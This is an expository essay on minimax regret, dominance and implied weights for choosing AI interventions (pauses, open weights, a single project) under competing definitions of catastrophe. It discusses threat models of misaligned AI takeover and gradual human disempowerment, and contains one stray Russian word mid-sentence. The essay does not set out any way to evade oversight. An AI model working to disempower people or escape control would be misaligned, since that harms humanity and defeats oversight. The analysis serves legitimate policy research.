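# Minimax regret and robust decision-making for AI interventions whose sign is uncertain

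## How the definition of catastrophe can reverse the value of an AI intervention

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can say how likely the possibilities are. The chooser works out how far each option might fall short of the best choice available, then picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Robust decision-making is a looser name for a family of methods with a similar aim, which is to find options that perform tolerably well across many possibilities instead of the option that does best on average. Planners have applied these methods to climate change, infrastructure and other problems where forecasts have a poor record.

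Many researchers and AI developers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity, and they have proposed interventions against it, such as a new law, a research programme or a halt to development. An intervention's sign is positive if it makes things better than not intervening would, and negative if it makes them worse. For several well-known proposals, the sign depends on which outcomes count as a catastrophe, so an analyst could know exactly what a law would do and still not know whether to support it.

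### Three definitions of catastrophe

The most familiar definition of catastrophe is human extinction, as when someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, identifies two problems with this definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition should cover only premature extinction. And replacing humans with other beings need not be bad from an impartial point of view, provided those beings are as intelligent and as capable of feeling. Her revised definition is therefore the premature end of all intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. In arguments about AI policy, though, "extinction" usually means the end of human beings, even if other intelligent beings replace them.

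Greaves also thinks that defining catastrophe as extinction leaves out too much, because a lasting worldwide dictatorship could be about as bad without killing everyone. A definition that includes permanent disempowerment covers that case. Humanity survives but irreversibly loses control of its future, to AI systems or to a small group using them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, people lose the leverage that came with them, and companies grown rich from automation can spend their money on swaying policy and public opinion towards more of it. In a mild version, people stay wealthy through shares or a universal basic income, but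 labour's share of the economy falls towards zero and almost all economic activity serves AI operations unrelated to human wants. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never drop. In a harsher version, people can no longer afford land, energy and other necessities.

Whether such a future will come about is a separate question from whether it would be a catastrophe. On the first question, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses the second in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The final premise of his argument is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and he grants that people can question it. Thorstad (2026),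 in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists some grounds for denying that a future without humanity would be catastrophic, such as that our descendants might have suffered, or that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

Curtailed potential sets a higher bar. Here the future ends up, for good, far worse than it could have been, whether or not anyone dies. The idea is close to one that Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On Ord's simplest reading, that happens when the best future still open is worth only a small fraction of the best one open before. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, describes a future that fails this test and no other. Many people, if someone asked them to picture utopia, might describe a society like the present one without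 its worst flaws and with plenty of whatever people now want. MacAskill calls this a common-sense utopia, and he thinks that the step from today's world to it might be very small beside the further step to the best futures within reach. If humanity settled there permanently, nobody need have died and humans could still be in charge. (MacAskill himself keeps the word "catastrophe" for outcomes such as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and calls the shortfall a failure of flourishing.)

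The definitions come apart on particular futures. Anyone who fears disempowerment will fear the pathogen too, but read literally, permanent disempowerment needs survivors.

| Future | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen kills everyone and nothing intelligent replaces them | Catastrophe | No: nobody survives to lose control | Catastrophe |
| Humans die out early, and sentient AI successors lead excellent lives for ages afterwards | Catastrophe | No: nobody survives to lose control | No |
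| People live comfortably in an economy that serves AI systems and that they can no longer steer | No | Catastrophe | Catastrophe for Kulveit and colleagues; no, if what the AI systems do is itself of very great value |
| Humans govern a common-sense utopia that never gets any better | No | No | Catastrophe |

MacAskill uses illustrative figures to show how much this can matter. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and that if it does, its future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the 20% risk would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising it from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk altogether.

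The same arithmetic can change an intervention's sign. Suppose a measure raises the probability of survival from 80% to 100% but lowers the value of the surviving future from 10% to 7%. The expected total falls from 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% to 1 × 0.07 = 7%. Someone who cares only about survival would strongly favor the measure, while someone who cares about curtailed potential would have reason to oppose it. The 10% is a guess, since nobody knows how to measure the value of the surviving future, and MacAskill concedes that it is unclear how far anyone can raise that value.

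Three real proposals could make one kind of catastrophe less likely but another more likely. A pause in developing more powerful AI could lower the risk of extinction by giving safety research time to catch up, but it could curtail humanity's potential if it became a permanent ban. Open weights, the practice of publishing the learned numbers needed to run and modify a model, could protect against permanent disempowerment by denying any one group a monopoly, but it could raise the risk of extinction by giving would-be mass murderers the same tools. A single centralized project could reduce the risk of extinction by ending the race between rival developers, but it could make permanent disempowerment more likely because a few people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

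### Not knowing the effects, and not agreeing on what counts

An intervention's sign can be uncertain because we don't know what the intervention will do. It can also be uncertain because people disagree about which outcomes matter, even when they predict the same effects.

A distinction in DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025) helps to sort such doubts. DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including considerations nobody has discovered yet. He separates two requirements, both concerning the variable that the intervention targets, such as the chance that AI systems take over. Outcome robustness means that moving the target variable in the chosen direction would be net positive. Implementation robustness means that the intervention does move the variable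 that way, and does not also move other variables in directions that might outweigh the gain.

DiGiovanni's example of a failure of outcome robustness is about space settlement. A safety programme might aim to have humans spread through space instead of misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want). He thinks it is unclear which would be better, because "human" and "misaligned AI" are coarse categories that could differ systematically in many ways. Possible encounters with alien civilizations make the comparison harder, as does acausal trade, a kind of cooperation between agents who never interact and only reason about one another. He also gives examples of failed implementation. Safety work might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of disempowerment it was supposed to lower. Or it might raise the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a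 war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check one kind of robustness and forget the other.

Disagreements about complacency and war are mostly about prediction. In the space example, two people may disagree because they have different expectations of human and AI settlers, or because they would value the same galaxy differently. Treating each definition of catastrophe as a separate scenario handles only the disagreement about value. The analyst still has to estimate what the intervention would do under each definition.

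People who share a definition of catastrophe can still disagree about whether an intervention is good if their predictions differ. DiGiovanni's compilation *Quotes* includes a passage from a 2025 interview with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. She describes the view that having fewer AI developers would be safer, since they could coordinate more easily and an outside body could regulate them more easily. She then asks what happens when so few people hold such a powerful technology, which she thinks has historically gone very badly. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Someone who puts it at 50% may accept concentrated power as a sad necessity, but for someone who puts it at 0.1%, the same policy creates far more risk than it removes. Because they disagree about a prediction,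 evidence might in principle bring them closer.

### How safety work can backfire

Such doubts are common in the field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, discussed them in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing net good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49."

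Karnofsky's example of a project that "seems really nice" was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A promising technique might draw researchers away from one that would have worked, or persuade people that they had solved the problem when they had not. Wiblin added that a human group could use the technique to seize power. Karnofsky then questioned the values used to judge these effects. Perhaps AI systems would have made better rulers than humans, and perhaps a human who took over the world would be more likely to inflict suffering on purpose.

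People repeat Karnofsky's 51/49 remark without its context, which was a judgment of individuals' choices by their effects over billions of years. He more or less agreed with Wiblin that 60/40 becomes reasonable as the scope shrinks. He also accepted that doing far more of every kind of safety work at once would probably have better odds than 51/49, because individual errors partly cancel. He still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on.

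Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, starts from Karnofsky's remark and collects the routes to harm that he personally takes seriously. Most of them concern effects:

- Bad regulation can make matters worse, and many policies could raise the risk of conflict between great powers. Centralizing power invites authoritarian rule, while spreading it invites misuse.
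- Activists can turn people against their own cause.
- Weak or misleading research can give companies a safe reputation they have not earned.
- Attempts to control AI systems can set up an adversarial relationship with them.
- A field that grows and professionalizes can lose its integrity.
- Safety work can speed up AI, through its technical by-products or by attracting talent and money. Schmied's list gives as the notorious case the part that safety activity played, to varying extents, in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

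Two further entries depend at least partly on values. A human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, and much safety work makes a human takeover relatively more likely. Future AI systems may also matter morally in their own right, which would make preventing human extinction less valuable and would mean that some methods of controlling AI could cause great suffering.

DiGiovanni's compilation includes another way safety work can backfire, from the writer Wei Dai. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders, who won't deploy a system until those problems are fixed. Solving them brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to work on the problems the leaders cannot see.

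None of this shows how often safety work backfires. Schmied's own guess, which he holds very loosely, is a "maybe 60%" chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far. He left out ways it could backfire that he found implausible, such as failed predictions of doom making the field lose its credibility. When a commenter suggested that a pause might lead to a ban and so deny humanity the benefits of AI, Schmied replied that he considers permanent stagnation unlikely because factions that want to grow would eventually win. DiGiovanni goes further and doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation without being arbitrary.

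### Deep uncertainty about the definitions themselves

DiGiovanni's doubt is an instance of deep uncertainty, where people can list the possibilities but cannot agree on probabilities for them, or defend the ones they give. The RAND guide *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* says this can arise over the models that describe how a system works, the probability distributions over its key variables, or the way to weigh and value outcomes. Ignorance about complacent companies or future wars concerns the models and the distributions. A dispute over what counts as catastrophe concerns the value of outcomes, to which some analysts would not assign probabilities at all.

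Part of their case is that a definition of catastrophe can't be checked against events the way ordinary probabilities can. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to each of many events can later check how many of them happened. But two observers could agree on every fact about the comfortable economy that serves AI systems, including what people earn and how they feel about their lives, and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had taken place.

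Greaves finds this kind of disagreement even about extinction. On a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents all the lives that would have followed. The implications are less clear on a person-affecting view, which (roughly) judges outcomes by whether they are better or worse for particular people. People who give very strong priority to reducing suffering may not think extinction is bad at all. Part of the dispute depends on facts, especially whether humanity's AI successors could feel anything, but knowing all the facts would not settle the choice between these views.

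Another reason to evaluate an intervention under each definition separately is that governments, companies, researchers and voters all have a stake in whether to pause AI development, but they do not share a definition of catastrophe. MacAskill remarks that most people care much more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, while he gives work on the two roughly similar priority. An analyst who gave the extinction definition a weight of 70% and the curtailed-potential definition 10% would be taking a side while appearing only to calculate, and people on the other side could fairly ask where the numbers came from. Reporting the results separately avoids that dispute over weights.

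Many Bayesian decision theorists reply that a person can have degrees of belief about which definition is right, as about anything else, and that choosing a pause over no pause implies some range of weights on the definitions, even if nobody states them. They think it is better to state the weights, so that others can criticize them, than to leave them implicit in a decision rule.

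## Building the table of options and definitions

An analyst can use a table to report an intervention's results separately under each definition. Each row is an option, each column is a definition of catastrophe, and each cell holds a score for how well the option does under that definition. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to let the reader follow the same arithmetic from one decision rule to the next.

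| Option | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 25 | 45 | 75 |
| Long pause | 85 | 60 | 30 |
| Open weights | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| Single project | 65 | 35 | 40 |
| One developer pausing alone | 20 | 40 | 70 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For example, someone who counts only extinction as a catastrophe would give the long pause an 85 after considering everything they expect it to do. Scores are not probabilities, so this 85 doesn't mean that humanity has an 85% chance of surviving.

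In the first row, rival companies keep building more powerful systems under roughly the present rules. In a long pause, all the leading developers stop for many years. Under open weights, these developers publish their strongest models. Under a single project, they merge into one effort that governments oversee. If one developer pauses alone, its rivals continue, so the scores stay close to those in the first row.

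The scores follow the trade-offs described earlier. Compared with continuing as now, the long pause gains 60 points under extinction and loses 45 under curtailed potential. Open weights gain 45 points under permanent disempowerment and lose 5 under extinction. The single project gains 40 under extinction and loses 10 under permanent disempowerment. Each option's effect therefore changes sign between columns.

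This layout is close to the standard one in decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski set out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026). A decision maker has a choice set C of available actions and a set S of "states of nature", the ways the world might turn out to be. A welfare function w(c, s) gives the value of action c if s is the true state. In the worked example, w(long pause, extinction) = 85. The decision maker wants to pick the action with the highest value in the true state, but doesn't know which state that is.

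### Why the columns overlap

In an ordinary decision table, exactly one column turns out to be true. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives the example of a firm that will face either a recession or a boom, but not both.

Definitions of catastrophe don't exclude each other like that. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes existential risk as the risk of curtailing the future's potential moral value, either through extinction or through a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Extinction is then one way of curtailing potential, so the same event can count as a catastrophe in two columns at once. (The exception is an extinction that leaves flourishing successors.)

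Because the columns overlap, the chances of the three catastrophes need not add up to 100%, and an analyst can't treat them as the probabilities of the columns. Scores in different columns also constrain each other. If two options would leave survivors with equally good futures but one carries less risk of extinction, that one should also do better under curtailed potential, because it makes a good future more likely. This doesn't hold if flourishing successors would have replaced the humans.

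The long pause can score 85 under extinction and only 30 under curtailed potential if it makes survival more likely but damages the future enough to outweigh that gain. Anyone who gives a pause a low score under curtailed potential is claiming that the damage would be that large, and should be able to explain what would cause it.

Using the definitions as columns keeps disagreement about them visible, even though they overlap. An analyst could avoid the overlap by using mutually exclusive outcomes instead, such as everyone dying, people surviving but losing control, or people keeping control of a mediocre future. But which outcome happens depends partly on the option chosen, so the analyst would need a probability for each outcome under each option, and a value for each outcome. The people who disagreed about the definitions would then disagree about those values.

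### Splitting a column by what might happen

A single column can hide a disagreement about facts. Under curtailed potential, the score for a long pause depends heavily on whether restrictions on technology tend to lapse or persist. The pause might score 50 if they lapse but only 10 if they persist. An analyst who enters 30 has averaged the two as if they were equally likely, which brings a probability into a method meant for cases where nobody can defend one.

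The analyst could instead split the column into "curtailed potential, restrictions lapse" and "curtailed potential, restrictions stick", and score every option under both. Each scenario should describe the world rather than one particular option, or the other rows will make no sense. The extinction column may need a similar split, because the single project's 65 presumably depends on how likely AI systems are to escape human control, and well-informed people disagree widely about that.

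This pairing of values with facts goes back at least to a 2003 RAND report on long-term policy, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes. They calculate regret, the gap between an option's performance and the best performance available, for every combination of a future and a "value measure", meaning a way of judging how good a future is. For strategy j in future f, judged by values m:

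Regret_m(j, f) = [the highest Performance_m(j′, f) over all strategies j′] − Performance_m(j, f)

Lempert and his co-authors call a strategy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of futures and under different value measures, so a plan that works by only one group's standards would not qualify. Here, the definitions of catastrophe are the value measures and the empirical scenarios are the futures, and three definitions with two scenarios each make six columns. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines the philosophical case for this kind of robustness. It notes the requirement about values but sets it aside for simplicity, so its arguments deal only with uncertainty about facts.

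Splitting a column into two with the same scores does not change which option maximin (which picks the option with the highest worst score) or minimax regret picks. Puppe and Schlag include this among the axioms that characterize both rules, on the grounds that describing the possibilities in more detail should not change anyone's preferences if every outcome stays the same. Splitting does affect a rule that counts how many columns an option passes, because one definition then counts twice. When the scores differ, as with the 50 and the 10, splitting shows a bad result that the average hid. The worked example keeps its three columns and leaves the 30 as it is.

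### Suffering as a possible fourth definition

Some people worry most about futures that contain enormous amounts of suffering, which none of the three columns records directly. Lukas Gloor's essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, last updated in 2021, discusses suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. His examples include a future with an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals live very well and 1% suffer greatly, though someone who judges by curtailed potential might call that future very good.

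A column for astronomical suffering could reverse the value of preventing extinction. Suffering may now exist on only one small planet, so most possible suffering would come after humanity or its machines had spread through space. If humans died out first and nothing replaced them, that suffering would never happen. A surviving humanity might relieve suffering elsewhere, but Gloor thinks there is probably little of it, because the observable universe looks empty. For someone whose main concern is to reduce suffering, saving humanity from a pathogen might therefore do more harm than good.

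Gloor holds this conclusion tentatively. He guesses that 80% to 93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay the settlement of space, because the survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such catastrophes would then make settlement 10% to 20% more likely. Prevention would still have some benefit by suffering-focused standards, since a civilization rebuilt after a collapse might have worse values and more dangerous politics than the present one. He suspects this benefit is too small to make up for the added risk, but finds the balance hard to assess.

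His view of AI is different, because a misaligned AI system that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. It could settle space itself. If it were indifferent to suffering, it could also create vast numbers of suffering minds as tools or as characters in simulations. Preventing that is probably good even for someone who cares only about suffering. Gloor worries about a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI system human values and the result is worse than if they had failed completely.

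So an analyst who added this fourth column would need to split it by the cause of extinction. A long pause might score well for preventing an AI takeover but badly for preventing an engineered plague. Gloor does not welcome extinction. He thinks people focused on suffering should not increase the risk of it, and should look for measures that people with other values can also accept.

### Too few columns or too many

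With the options, scores and decision rule held fixed, the choice can still vary markedly with the set of states, as Dominitz and Manski point out. If the set is too small, an analyst will wrongly dismiss some options as dominated. (One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one.)

An analyst could easily make this mistake with the worked example. Without the column for permanent disempowerment, continuing as now scores higher than open weights under both extinction (25 to 20) and curtailed potential (75 to 60). The analyst would discard open weights, even though they score 90 in the missing column, the highest score in the table. Without the column for curtailed potential, the long pause dominates every other option except open weights, so the analyst would discard continuing as now.

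If the set of definitions is too large, options that should be eliminated will survive because they do well in a column that should not be there. Anyone could rescue a poor option by inventing a definition that favors it. A set that is too large or too small also gives the wrong lowest scores and largest regrets, which makes maximin and minimax regret unreliable.

Dominitz and Manski associate too small a set of states with "incredible certitude", a strong belief that has no credible foundation, and too large a set with nihilism, or ignoring credible information. They think an intelligent decision maker specifies a realistic set, though they acknowledge that "realistic" is vague too. Economists can narrow the set by ruling out states that conflict with the data. For definitions of catastrophe, a workable substitute for this test might be to include any that people with a stake in the decision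 hold and can defend when challenged. Suffering-focused views would probably qualify.

RAND's 2003 report advises analysts to err on the side of keeping doubtful futures, because leaving out one that matters usually does more damage than including one that turns out to be impossible. They can examine the pivotal futures later and remove any that prove implausible.

That advice is sensible when people will inspect the results and argue about them. It is riskier for an analyst who plans to apply minimax regret mechanically, because a single eccentric column can decide the outcome. The statistician L. J. Savage, who proposed the rule, recognized a related problem, which the RAND report mentions in a footnote. In a group decision, a view has the same influence whether one person or millions hold it.

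### What each rule has to compare

Only some decision rules rely on a score of 60 meaning the same thing in every column of the table.

| Rule | What the analyst compares | What the scores must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Options within one column at a time | A ranking in each column |
| Satisficing | Each score with a standard for its own column | An acceptable level in each column |
| Maximin | The lowest score of each option, whichever column it is in | Levels that mean the same in every column |
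| Minimax regret | The largest regret of each option, whichever column it is in | Differences that mean the same in every column |

Testing for dominance requires the least information because it uses only the ranking of the options on each outcome. An analyst could replace the extinction scores with "first, second, third, joint fourth" and still find the same options dominated. One expert could rank the options by extinction and another by curtailed potential, without having to agree on anything else.

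Satisficing, which judges an option by whether it reaches an acceptable level, also lets each column keep its own units. One column could hold probabilities of survival and another percentages of the best feasible future, with no need to convert between them. Someone still has to set the acceptable level for each column, and people will disagree about those levels.

Under maximin, an analyst chooses the option c with the highest minimum w(c, s) across all states s. The lowest score for the long pause is 30, under curtailed potential, and the lowest for open weights is 20, under extinction. To say that the pause has the better worst case, the analyst must judge that a 30 under curtailed potential is a better result than a 20 under extinction.

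Minimax regret chooses the option c that minimizes the maximum, over all states s, of

[the highest w(d, s) over all options d] − w(c, s)

Under curtailed potential, the long pause falls 45 points short of the best option, which is continuing as now. Under extinction, open weights fall 65 points short of the best option, which is the pause. An analyst can call 45 the smaller loss only if a point is worth the same in both columns. The columns' zero points don't have to match, because adding 10 to every extinction score would leave all the regrets the same, though it might change a maximin choice. But changing the size of a point can reverse a minimax regret choice, as Wilson shows in *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling* just by counting money in cents instead of euros.

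Minimax regret uses only differences within columns, but Puppe and Schlag show that the formal case for the rule still depends on some comparison of levels between columns. In their example, the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in a bad state, and 10, 20 and 25 in a good state. One option yields 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, while another yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second option because its worst payoff is one point higher, regardless of the payoffs in the good state. But a rule that ignored the bad state and picked the first option would also satisfy all the axioms that the mathematician John Milnor used in 1954 to justify maximin. Those axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap and the analyst adds one further axiom. Puppe and Schlag find that minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way.

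The worked example puts every column on the same scale from 0 to 100, which assumes that the ranges overlap. Some people would reject that assumption, perhaps because they think even the safest option leaves a danger of extinction far worse than any disappointment about the quality of the future. For them, the two columns would have no scores in common, and these arguments for maximin and minimax regret would fail.

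### Why the exchange rate is a value judgement

No fact about the world determines how much lost potential is as bad as a given risk of extinction. One answer follows from MacAskill's illustrative figures of an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising the surviving future's value from 10% to 11% of the best feasible one adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%. With these figures, a percentage point of potential is worth eight times as much as a percentage point of survival.

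Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would weigh the outcomes differently. In a world of about eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, and such a person might give very little weight to improving the far future by comparison.

Gloor describes such disagreements as differences in the gaps that people see between outcomes. People who put suffering first see the largest gap between a future of astronomical suffering and everything else, while those who put flourishing first see it between a vast paradise and everything else. The второй group may think that a small paradise confined to Earth is not all that good by comparison. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate on preventing extinction versus improving the futures in which humanity survives shows that the matter is unsettled. One contributor thought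 the most honest answer was "I genuinely have no idea". Another objected to the question itself, arguing that improving those futures also reduces existential risk.

Economists meet the same difficulty in social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* links the two problems. If the columns stood for people instead of definitions, a government that wanted to help the worst-off person would have to compare people's levels of welfare. It would need a common unit to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

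The worked example assumes that equal scores are equally good in every column and that a point is worth the same in every column. In a real decision, an analyst would have to defend both assumptions. This is true even if the analyst declines to give the definitions probabilities, because doubling the value of a point in one column has the same effect on a weighted total as doubling that column's weight.

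## Dominance and the weights a choice implies

Dominance is the least controversial way to shorten a list of options. In the worked example, continuing as now scores 25, 45 and 75, while one developer pausing alone scores 20, 40 and 70. Continuing is 5 points better under every definition, so nobody who accepts the scores has a reason to choose the lone pause. The other four options remain. The single project comes closest to elimination, because the long pause beats it under extinction and permanent disempowerment. It stays on the list only because it scores 10 points higher than the long pause under curtailed potential.

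This reasoning is a form of Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage imagined a businessman considering whether to buy a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Someone who cannot decide between the definitions of catastrophe can reject the lone pause in the same way.

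The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and later the computer scientist Judea Pearl, showed that the principle holds only if the choice does not affect how likely each possibility is. Suppose a company reasons that a more powerful model would leave it better off whether war breaks out or peace holds. If building the model makes war much more likely, the company may still be better off without it. This problem mostly does not arise when the possibilities are definitions of catastrophe, since pausing AI development does not change which definition is right. It may arise when they are factual scenarios. An analyst who splits the curtailed-potential column by whether restrictions lapse or persist has to consider that a long pause could make the restrictions more likely to persist.

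### Why dominance rarely goes further

Savage remarked that people can seldom reach a decision by dominance. The long pause, open weights and the single project are each better than continuing as now in some columns and worse in others, so none of them dominates it or is dominated by it.

Adding columns makes dominance rarer. If an independent coin toss decided which of two options ranked higher in each column, one option would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three columns, but only one time in 32 with six. In real decisions, dominance is often rarer than this because the feature that helps an option in one column hurts it in another.

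Jim Mitre of RAND discusses two proposals in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A government effort modelled on the Manhattan Project makes sense to anyone focused on keeping the United States ahead in AI, but it might spur China to race, which would make the world less stable. A moratorium until developers are certain they can control the technology would deal with the danger of a rogue AI system, but it might let another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd count five such problems for US national security and warn against concentrating too much on any one. If those problems were the columns of a decision table, neither proposal would dominate the other.

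Dominance is more useful for comparing versions of the same proposal. If two pauses are equally long, the one with better inspections and a clearer procedure for ending it might well do better in every scenario.

### Beating an option with a mixture

No individual option beats the single project under all three definitions, but a mixture of 70% long pause and 30% continuing as now does. Its score under extinction is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 25 = 67, and the same weights give its scores in the other columns.

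| | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Curtailed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% long pause, 30% continue as now | 67 | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| Single project | 65 | 35 | 40 |

Any share of the pause between two thirds and seven ninths would also win in every column.

Suppose someone gives each definition a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. Whatever the weights, the mixture's total is higher than the single project's. The mixture's total is an average of the totals for the pause and for continuing, and an average can't be higher than both of its inputs, so at least one of those two options also has a higher total than the single project. The single project therefore can't have the highest total under any weights, although it is the maximin choice because its lowest score, 35, is the highest of the four options' lowest scores.

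This result doesn't depend on how many points of extinction are worth a point of curtailed potential, because every comparison stays within one column, but it does depend on the spacing of the scores in each column. If the single project scored 72 under extinction instead of 65, no mixture would beat it in every column, and it would be the best choice under some weights. An analyst whose scores could be off by seven points should not rule out the single project.

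It is less clear whether a mixture of policies means anything in practice. It could be a lottery in which a government has a 70% chance of pausing and a 30% chance of continuing. The world would still get either the whole pause or none of it, so the score under extinction would be 85 or 25, and 67 is the average weighted by those chances. People accept lotteries for school places and military drafts, but few would want one to settle the future of AI, and whoever disliked the result would want to draw again.

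The mixture could also be a portfolio, with some of each policy at once. This works well when the parts don't affect each other. If a hospital gives one treatment to 70% of its patients and another to the rest, the overall result will be close to the weighted average. AI developers compete, so their choices affect each other's results. If one of five equal developers paused, a simple average of 20% pause and 80% continuing would give scores of 37, 48 and 66, but the lone pause in the worked example scores 20, 40 and 70 because the rivals carry on. A grantmaker with a small budget is more like the hospital, though its grants for a pause and for faster progress might cancel out.

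A shorter pause, or one that covers only some kinds of system, could do better or worse than the average of pausing and continuing, so the analyst should score it directly in its own row.

These practical doubts do not give anyone who uses weights a reason to choose the single project, because the argument about weighted totals relies only on the arithmetic of averages and holds even if nobody can carry out the mixture. The doubts do matter to someone who rejects weights. If the mixture cannot be carried out, no available option beats the single project under every definition, so that person can reasonably keep considering it.

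### Working back from a choice to its weights

The same arithmetic can show what weights would justify a given choice. Call the weight on extinction *a* and the weight on permanent disempowerment *b*, which leaves 1 − *a* − *b* for curtailed potential. The weighted totals are:

- Continue as now: 75 − 50*a* − 30*b*
- Long pause: 30 + 55*a* + 30*b*
- Open weights: 60 − 40*a* + 30*b*
- Single project: 40 + 25*a* − 5*b*

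The long pause beats open weights when 95*a* > 30, or *a* > 6/19 (about 0.32). The weight *b* cancels out because open weights lead the pause by 30 points under both of the other definitions. The pause beats continuing when 105*a* + 60*b* > 45, or 7*a* + 4*b* > 3. If it beats continuing, it also beats the single project, for the reason given above.

| Option | When it has the highest total |
|---|---|
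| Long pause | *a* > 6/19 and 7*a* + 4*b* > 3 |
| Open weights | *a* < 6/19 and 2*a* + 12*b* > 3 |
| Continue as now | 7*a* + 4*b* < 3 and 2*a* + 12*b* < 3 |
| Single project | Never |

An analyst who uses equal weights to avoid taking sides still decides the result, because the top two options are so close. Equal weights give the pause 58.3, open weights 56.7, continuing 48.3 and the single project 46.7. If the weight on extinction drops from a third to 0.30 and the other two definitions share the rest equally, open weights win by 58.5 to 57.

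A large weight can reflect either credence in a definition or the value of a point under it. Suppose someone puts 20% credence on extinction and 40% on each of the other two definitions. If points are worth the same under every definition, open weights score 64, while the pause and continuing each score 53. If they think a point under extinction is worth three times as much as a point elsewhere, the weights become about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, and the pause scores highest. So a government can choose the pause without thinking that extinction is likely to be the right definition.

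### The Bayesian objection

These figures make the Bayesian objection to leaving the definitions unweighted more precise. A government that declines to weight the definitions but chooses the long pause acts as if it gave extinction a weight above 0.32.

The Bayesian can add that choices made without weights may conflict with each other. Suppose one ministry approves a measure that gains 10 points under extinction and loses 15 under curtailed potential. A second ministry approves one that loses 12 points under extinction and gains 13 under curtailed potential. Neither measure affects permanent disempowerment. The first decision makes sense only if a point of extinction is worth at least 1.5 points of potential, and the second only if it is worth at most about 1.08. If the effects are additive, the government loses 2 points under each definition, so approving neither measure dominates approving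 both. The ministries would have avoided this loss if they had used the same weights.

The objection is right about the pause, but it needs changing for the single project. No weights would select that project, so someone who chooses it is not committed to any hidden weights. Most Bayesians would regard choosing an option that no weights support as a worse fault than relying on hidden weights.

One reply is that a person's weights can be imprecise. Someone might accept any weight from 0.2 to 0.5 for extinction, with the other two definitions sharing the remainder equally, and reject an option only if another beats it across the whole range. Open weights beat continuing as now across that range, and the long pause beats the single project, so continuing and the single project are both rejected. The pause and open weights remain, because the pause wins above 0.32 and open weights win below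 it. If the person then picks the pause because it seems easier to reverse, that does not show that they weigh extinction above 0.32.

Bayesians reply that the ends of the range are arbitrary too, and that assigning probabilities to the weights within it would bring back a single average weight. They add that someone with imprecise weights could approve both ministries' measures, since each is acceptable under some weight in a wide enough range. That person can avoid this by comparing whole plans instead of single measures, because approving both is worse than approving neither under any weight. This seems a good answer for one careful person, but it is harder to apply in a government whose ministries do not consult each other.

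Another reply is that groups make most decisions about AI policy, and their members hold different weights. Take a committee of three, each of whom counts only one of the definitions, and let them vote on two options at a time:

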